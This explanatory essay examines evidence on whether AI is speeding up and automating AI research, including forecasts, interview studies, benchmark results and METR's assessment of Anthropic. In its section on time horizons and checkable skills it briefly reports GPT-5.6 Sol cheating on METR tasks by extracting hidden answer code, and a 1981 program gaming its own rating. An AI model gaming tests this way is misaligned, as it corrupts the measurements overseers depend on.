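Critics often object that models trained on AI-written text deteriorate over successive generations, losing rare facts and accumulating small mistakes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* calls this worry outdated because the deterioration occurs mostly when a single model trains on its own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by filtering heavily, removing duplicates, and mixing in human data and other models' output.

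AI research suits this approach, partly because AI companies already employ the experts. But not all of it is easy to check. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that AI would also have to learn skills such as research taste and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months, and learning how to use it would take longer.

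Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for frontier labs, also faces a shortage of experts. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, he needs people skilled at attacking models, and there are few to hire. He says going too fast would just "produce slop". Money and AI are already easing this constraint, though. According to invertedpassion, data generation is a $10 billion industry, and agents could help with each step, starting with interviewing the human expert.

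The bottleneck is probably tighter outside AI research. Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, argues in Transformer that an AI able to master many digital fields would have found an efficient way to learn, and might need only a little real-world data to confirm that the method works elsewhere. Such efficient learning is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Sceptics answer that models can't simulate messy environments they don't yet understand. In biology, even a brilliant AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing.

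In the same article, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to need "mind-stretching" amounts of expert data in every field. By November 2026, according to Salvaggio, Patel thought AI was a couple of months from matching the best human AI researchers but might take until 2030 to match the best experts in every field. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the stronger claim that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

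### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The other five came from nonprofits, a startup and large technology companies.

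Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI gets better at programming, works with less and less supervision, and eventually does research, but they disagreed about what would happen next. In 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. They named compute as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Only two, however, clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively.

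Twenty of the 25 also named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 people held this view despite voicing technical doubts about an explosion.

People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and some participants noted that companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Views did not always follow affiliation. One frontier researcher expected change to be "much more gradual" than the all-or-nothing picture suggests, while a professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means", an outcome Narayanan hopes to prevent.

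The study is better evidence of why researchers hold these views than of how common they are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part. They found seven participants through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. One author developed the categories, and Claude helped classify some of the answers. The interviews took place more than a year ago, before much of the recent progress in automating research.

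### Where the two cases disagree on the facts

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it. They think existing answers are based on less reliable data than most people realise.

The speed of progress depends partly on how much a better researcher can learn from the same number of experiments. If good judgement can replace most trial and error, a million AI researchers could speed up progress enormously on today's chips. But if even the best researchers can't predict which ideas will work, they will spend most of their time waiting for experimental results. Progress also depends on whether their best ideas would work at a scale small enough for them to test.

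The two sides also disagree about how much progress additional research effort would produce. Both accept that research tends to get harder, but examples from fields with only human researchers can't show whether better AI would offset the added difficulty.

People who expect gradual progress disagree about how much it depends on human staff. If chips set the pace, a company that doubled its chips and hired nobody should progress much faster. If human judgement and organisation set the pace, the same company would soon have more results than its staff could use. In that case, progress could run away only if AI also took over the remaining human work, including deciding what is worth studying. People also disagree about whether AI can learn to do that work from tasks that a computer can mark.

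## Whether beating humans at coding is enough to automate research

A company whose AI wrote code better and faster than any person would still not have automated its research. Its researchers would still decide what to try and interpret the results. How much faster the company progressed would depend on how much of the work is coding and whether AI also learned to do the rest.

### Why faster coding helps only in part

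In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation leaves the other parts taking as long as before. The same is true of research. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding then takes 4 days and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64 days, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only raise this to 1.67. If AI instead sped up 95 days' worth of the work tenfold, the project would take 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 days, about 6.9 times as fast. These shares are illustrative, since nobody has published a full breakdown of AI research by task.

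The formula treats research as a fixed list of steps done one after another. In practice, a team often writes the code for one experiment while another is running, in which case faster coding may save no time. But researchers might also change how they work when code takes almost no time to write, such as by checking every experiment for bugs before it starts or choosing projects that need a lot of code and few chips. The true speed-up could therefore be smaller or larger than the formula gives.

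### What research needs besides code

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them, much as companies divide the work between research engineers and research scientists. Selection includes interpreting the results, and researchers often call skill at it "research taste".

A new training method may do no better than the old one in a small test. The idea may be bad, but the code could also have a bug, the settings could be wrong, or the method could help only larger models. Someone has to decide whether to use more chips to test it. A computer can usually check code by running it, but there is no such test for whether a researcher was right to abandon an idea.

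Taste in choosing experiments may matter a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which a factor of 3.25 came from choosing better experiments. These are guesses from a few people, but if they are roughly right, a company that had automated all its coding could still speed up severalfold by choosing better experiments.

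### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecast's first milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than an AI company's best coder. The company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has researchers, using 5% of its computing power. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of a researcher's work, including research taste.

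Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman AI coders would make coding about 100 times faster but software progress only five times faster. They got the second figure by multiplying several guesses. Companies could switch all their chips to the most urgent project (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs (1.2 to 2), and design more elaborate tests (1.1 to 1.5), but they would lose a little because copies of the same AI share blind spots. The product was 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 5.

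Under Amdahl's formula, coding would have to take up about 81% of research time for a hundredfold speed-up in coding to make research five times faster overall. The estimate therefore depends heavily on companies reorganising their research around much faster coding. Such a reorganisation is plausible, but the method is shaky. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied it to the superhuman researcher, they got a speed-up of 417, which they thought was too high. They settled on 25 instead, based mostly on surveys of AI researchers.

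Next they estimated how long people would need to get from the coder to the researcher without AI help or extra computing power. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be good enough. If it wasn't, their median estimate was four years. Four years of work takes about ten months at five times the normal pace, and about two months at 25 times. Because the pace would rise along the way, the median in their simulation was roughly four months.

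Kokotajlo and Lifland thought those four years would most likely go on new training exercises for AI, such as managing a team of coders through a long project. But they gave a 30% chance that the gap was a scientific problem, perhaps because research is much harder to grade than code. Faster coding would help least in that case, since closing the gap would require a new idea, yet their simulation applied the same speed-ups either way.

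The forecasters have changed their dates several times. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the original forecast and modelled coding and research taste separately. It moved the median date for a superhuman coder to December 2031, three to five years later than before, and predicted a slower rise from there to superintelligence. About two years of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that milestone. The earlier model had a bug and did not properly account for diminishing returns.

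After that, the forecast dates moved closer again. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this less demanding milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

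The biggest revision came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing, from which they inferred that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. They had not worked out why the model was wrong, and warned that they had published quickly.

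A speed-up of 1.7 is just above the 1.67 that instant coding would bring if coding were 40% of the work. So coding may take up more than 40% of the work, researchers may have reorganised their work around faster coding, or AI may already be helping with other tasks. We can't tell which from the figure alone, and it is only indirect evidence that AI's research taste is close to a top researcher's.

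### Tests of research ability

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data of an unexpected kind. The answers were not online for the agents to find.

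Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and additional credits for experiments. People set up the systems and fixed one software bug but gave no hints about the research. The original authors then graded the results from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would. The personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews impressed the graders, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own.

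The agents ran into trouble afterwards. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer rejected draft after draft for many of the same reasons the human graders gave, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the work. Both left more than half of their budget for running Claude unspent.

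Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, doubts that self-improvement will run away. But bias seems unlikely to explain the result, since both papers even broke the conference's page limit. When the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software, the model failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

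AI companies usually report tests with clearer scores. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, describes OpenAI's index of the abilities that lead towards recursive self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up the code that runs on chips, running machine-learning experiments, and helping to improve another model. OpenAI has not published the full tasks or explained how it combines the results, so the score does not measure the share of AI research that Sol can do. The 16-point rise suggests that Sol is a more useful research assistant than GPT-5.5, but it can't show which skills improved or whether Sol would choose a good research question.

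PostTrainBench tests a narrower job. An agent has a fixed amount of time to train a small language model to score well on question-answering tests. Clark cited this benchmark, on which the best AI systems scored about half as much as human researchers. The agent chooses its own methods, which requires some judgement, but the goal is fixed and a computer does the marking.

METR defines an AI's time horizon as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR's data, in which the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. At the faster rate, it grows almost sevenfold in a year.

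An AI with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. Suppose it completes half of all eight-hour tasks, and its chance of a fatal mistake is the same in each hour of work. It would then complete only about 3% of 40-hour tasks, because it would have to get through five eight-hour stretches in a row (0.5^5).

The horizon is also becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated its attempts to cheat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also point out that nobody knows what horizon would amount to automating all of a company's coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds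 up the companies' own engineers.

### Does any system get better at improving itself?

AIDE², a system from the company Weco, comes closer to self-improvement than these tests do. In its inner loop, an AI agent runs experiments. Its outer loop changes the agent's tools and instructions, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps those that raise the score. According to Huxiu, AIDE² found seven successive improvements in eight days without human help. The improved versions also did better on tasks they had not seen and cheated less often.

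This shows that an automated process can make an agent better at running experiments. But the improved agent might be no better than the original at finding the next improvement. To test that, Weco could have each version redesign the same agent with the same time and compute, and compare the results. Huxiu found no public evidence that AIDE², or any other system, had passed such a test.

The other results do not provide that evidence either. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's index, but people at OpenAI designed and trained both. In PostTrainBench, agents improve a different, much smaller model, and that model does not go on to train a successor. A longer time horizon makes AI more useful for research, which could help it build a better successor, but METR's tasks do not measure whether it does.

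### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

Even if the way AI improves itself doesn't change, AI could still speed up research by doing more kinds of tasks or by doing the same tasks with less compute. Tadepalli distinguishes these as capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. An AI that gets better at a task it can already do counts as more efficient, which is not how people usually use the word.

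Simpler models combine the two into a single quantity, which implies that enough mediocre researchers could replace a genius. Tadepalli, like Chan and colleagues, doubts this.

Suppose AI labour became so cheap that it was practically unlimited, but AI could still do only a share α of the tasks. People would have to do the rest. In Tadepalli's model, research could then go at most

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

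times as fast as the same people could manage without AI. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, no task can make up for another, and the limit is 1/(1 − α), the same as in Amdahl's formula. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6. Automating half the tasks would then allow a speed-up of at most about 6, and automating 90% would allow about 370. Cheaper AI labour brings research closer to the limit but can't raise it. Once research is near the limit, progress stalls unless AI learns to do more of the tasks.

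OpenAI has already used AI to make AI labour cheaper. A Chinese press report, henry's *GPT-5.6自己优化自己实锤了，新的左脚踩右脚已经出现* (2026), describes how GPT-5.6 rewrote some of the code that runs it and tested better ways to share work among machines. People set the goals and approved the changes. OpenAI's cost of serving its models fell by 20%, so the same budget could run 25% more AI labour, but the changes did not enable GPT-5.6 to do any new tasks.

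Learning new tasks isn't enough either if AI's efficiency stays the same. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 2,000. As AI learns more tasks, the company has to spread the same compute across all of them, so it never has more than 3,000 researchers' worth of labour.

A software explosion in this model therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates a separate version of r for each, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, he divides its yearly growth by the growth in research staff:

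0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Both rates are on a logarithmic scale, and correspond to growth of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons:

(1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

The horizon grows by 1.93 a year on the same scale, and better software accounts for about 46% of that growth. The 1.31 converts a longer horizon into a larger share of tasks automated. With each doubling of the horizon, AI automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The 0.39 is 1 − σ.

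Capability easily meets its condition, while efficiency barely does. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 combinations. In another 37%, only the capability condition held. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support one. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the combinations.

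That conclusion depends on measuring a task's difficulty by its length. In the model, an AI with a ten-hour horizon can do every research task that takes a person ten hours or less. But an experienced researcher might need only an hour to see that a method hasn't been tested rigorously enough, and the agents in the shadow evaluations got this wrong even though they had days left. If AI struggles with short tasks like these, its capability is growing more slowly than its time horizon, and capability could be the real constraint.

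The model could also be too pessimistic, because it counts better-than-human research taste only as a gain in efficiency and assumes that AI never takes over all the tasks. But it leaves out limits on the compute available for experiments, which could slow progress however good the AI researchers were.

### If only checkable skills speed up

AI may improve fastest at the parts of research that a computer can score automatically, such as writing code, making it run faster or lowering a model's error. Those parts would then speed up more than the rest, which would limit the pace of research as a whole. AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics while improving much more slowly in fields where good work is hard to recognise.

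Optimising for a score can also go wrong when the score differs from the real goal. Huxiu gives the example of EURISKO, a 1981 program that could revise its own rules. One rule earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is a recent example of the same problem.

AI's abilities are already uneven. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Computers can check a lot of work in both fields, so ease of checking doesn't explain this gap. Rapid progress in one technical skill therefore need not bring equal progress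 in another.

There are also reasons to expect AI to speed up more of research than coding. Parts of research taste can be turned into questions with checkable answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest asking AI to predict an experiment's result before it runs, or asking an AI whose knowledge stops six months ago which lines of research would succeed. Developers could also train AI on reviews of its research, since the AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations noticed many of the flaws that people did. But both papers were bad, so the evaluations don't show whether it would have recognised a good one. The rising win rates in Anthropic's test of next steps suggest that judgement can also improve quickly.

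It is also unclear how much original judgement a frontier company needs. If most of its gains come from steadily improving known measures, AI could automate much of its research without being able to write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development works this way.

### What would settle the question

AI companies could settle part of the question by publishing how their researchers spend their time. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the totals. The full list would show how much of the work is coding, and whether automation is spreading to choosing and interpreting experiments. Better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would also help. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing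 that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

OpenRSI, an early-stage research project, plans larger tests in which agents try to improve on published human methods for training models. Each run of one sample task uses 18,432 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to 768 chips running for a day. This is much closer to real development than a test on a tiny model. But the scoring is fixed in advance, so even a very good result wouldn't show whether AI can decide what is worth studying.

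Testing whether superhuman coding is enough to automate research would take shadow evaluations on dozens of papers, using the newest models and graders who did not know which papers people had written. A company could also give two groups of AI coders the same chips and time, and have its best scientists choose the experiments for one group while AI chose them for the other. If the group with scientists choosing its experiments made much more progress, superhuman coding would not be enough.

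To test whether AI is getting better at improving itself, the company could then give several generations of AI the same starting model and resources, and measure how much each improved the model on tests that none had seen. If later generations made larger gains without human help, that would be the evidence now missing. The company would still need to check whether the gains grew fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.

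## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

An AI system that can't yet run a research project well by itself can still help people work much faster. Estimates of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work by October 2026 range from hardly at all to twelvefold, largely because they measure different things.

### From more code to better models

Output per engineer is how much code or other work one person produces. Effective research effort is how much research the staff get done with AI's help, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The pace of improvement is how quickly the company's models get better. A gain in output per engineer usually leads to a smaller gain in the pace of improvement.

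Suppose engineers produce eight times as much code, and coding used to take up 40% of research. By Amdahl's formula, research effort rises by a factor of

1/(0.6 + 0.4/8) ≈ 1.54.

Finding better algorithms also takes experiments. If people and experiment compute matter equally, and the company has no more chips for experiments than it would have had anyway, algorithms improve √1.54 ≈ 1.24 times as fast. Training compute still grows at its old rate. If it used to provide half of all progress, eight times as much code makes the models improve (1.24 + 1)/2 = 1.12 times as fast.

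Amdahl's formula may be too strict, because extra code can sometimes make up for a shortage of other work. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 1, research effort would rise by a factor of 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3, and the models would improve about 1.26 times as fast. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates, Thomas Kwa used standard economic assumptions to argue that individual researchers who produce eight times the code more than double their productivity. That would still fall far short of doubling the pace of improvement.

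In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) ran this kind of calculation backwards, from a speedup to the research effort needed to produce it. The speedup came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast, and that would take the square of that increase in research effort, or four to nine times as much. The company would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much effort, though this figure is very uncertain. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which would speed up research more than hiring ten times as many people.

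### What the companies count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. That share doesn't translate directly into speed. Output would be five times as large if people wrote as much as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, but it would be unchanged if Claude only wrote lines that people would otherwise have typed.

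Anthropic's other figure comes closer to measuring output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Merged code has at least passed a review, which matters because METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. But engineers can merge a lot of code that makes little difference to the next model, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

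In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says no one would otherwise have done this work, so the fixes were useful but didn't save four years of anyone's time.

In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. If AI did that share instantly and people spent all the time they saved on the rest, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because supervision takes time and some of the work may be of little value. OpenAI published its own account of research acceleration in September 2026. Such accounts help readers follow a company's progress over time, but the company chooses which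 measures to publish.

### How fast people think they are

Surveys of researchers can cover all their work, including the parts that don't show up in a codebase, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI allowed. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is still a reason to distrust surveys.

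In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought this plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. In May 2026, METR's survey put the gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times.

That month METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk, but because of other evidence. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in the report.

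By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that the figure is surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. The agreement shows that a twelvefold gain in people's own work could be compatible with only a doubling of progress, but it can't confirm the poll average or the tenfold estimate, since the first comes from an informal poll and the second from a chain of rough assumptions.

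### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

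Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Their benchmark evidence is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before | Months of earlier progress in one year |
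|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and assume a distribution of task difficulty. Changing that distribution could put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the benchmarks make some acceleration likely, but they can't establish a doubling.

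METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than other developers did, in which case including the others would distort the comparison. The baseline could also exaggerate the speedup, because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025 and an ordinary pace afterwards would look fast. But AI was already giving some help during the baseline period, so a comparison with it leaves out part of AI's total effect.

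METR also had to judge whether Anthropic's progress had changed pace or jumped once. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single large jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. METR could add models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from when most of its employees could use it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change look more plausible.

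METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, which it had not expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI forecasting and safety, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

All these benchmarks use tasks with clear answers, and the newest models are reaching the maximum score on many of them, which makes further gains harder to measure. METR is unsure how closely the scores track broader ability. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks that a computer can check, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

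### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, bringing it to about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues inferred the same speed-up from AI when they revised their forecast.

A gain that large would be hard to get from faster coding alone. On the earlier assumptions, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would require about a 5.8-fold rise in research effort. If research tasks can't make up for one another, even instant coding could raise effort that much only if coding used to take up 83% of the work. But faster coding can also change which research gets done. An Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of coding, and that with AI's help the staff now test many more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet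 make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though staff described "signs of life".

METR had Anthropic's internal data on training compute and was confident that faster growth in it had not caused the acceleration. Training compute has been growing for years, so its usual growth was already part of the old pace, and only faster growth could explain an acceleration. If algorithms and training compute each used to triple effective compute every year, the old pace was 9-fold annual growth, and doubling that pace would mean 9² = 81-fold growth. With algorithms still only tripling effective compute, training compute would have to grow 27-fold a year.

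Training compute may still have mattered for individual models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, gives a larger training run as a likely reason for that model's jump. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that its staff made the advances behind the model without significant help from AI. METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. METR's 80% figure is for October 2026, when Anthropic had much better models to help with research.

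Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the compute that Anthropic uses for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from Greenblatt's formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a reason to give them four times as many chips. Software would then progress 4 times as fast (4^0.55 × 4^0.45), compared with about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55) without the extra chips. Splitting METR's 80% in proportion to the exponents attributes 44% to AI and 36% to extra R&D compute.

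This split depends on how much extra compute costs. Tadepalli assumes that the price of another chip stays the same however many the company uses. That is probably wrong, since the company may have to take chips away from training or from serving paying customers. If costs rise steeply, the company adds fewer chips and AI's share of the gain is larger. For AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its use. It is also debatable whether the extra compute should count as part of AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then in one sense it should. But the gain would still have depended on adding chips, and a software-driven explosion requires gains on a fixed stock of chips.

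Anthropic's models began improving roughly twice as fast in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a cause that doesn't involve AI assistance. OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough then. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

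Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support. On three measures, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models, although a fourth showed no acceleration. Anthropic's later adoption of reasoning training could well explain when it sped up. It is less clear why the faster pace lasted a year, since further ideas should have become harder to find. METR thinks help from AI is the main reason, but its grounds are mostly secret.

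Even Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But Cotra assumes that the human workforce has kept growing at about the same rate as before, in which case hiring could not explain the acceleration.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered and list the kinds of evidence removed, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster.

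Readers can therefore partly judge the benchmark estimates themselves, but have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR writes that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz thinks METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. The unpublished evidence may be less decisive than he suggests, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

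There are other reasons for some caution. Anthropic agreed to let METR check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and improving its models, but ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. METR disclosed all this itself, which counts in its favour.

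In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller figure.

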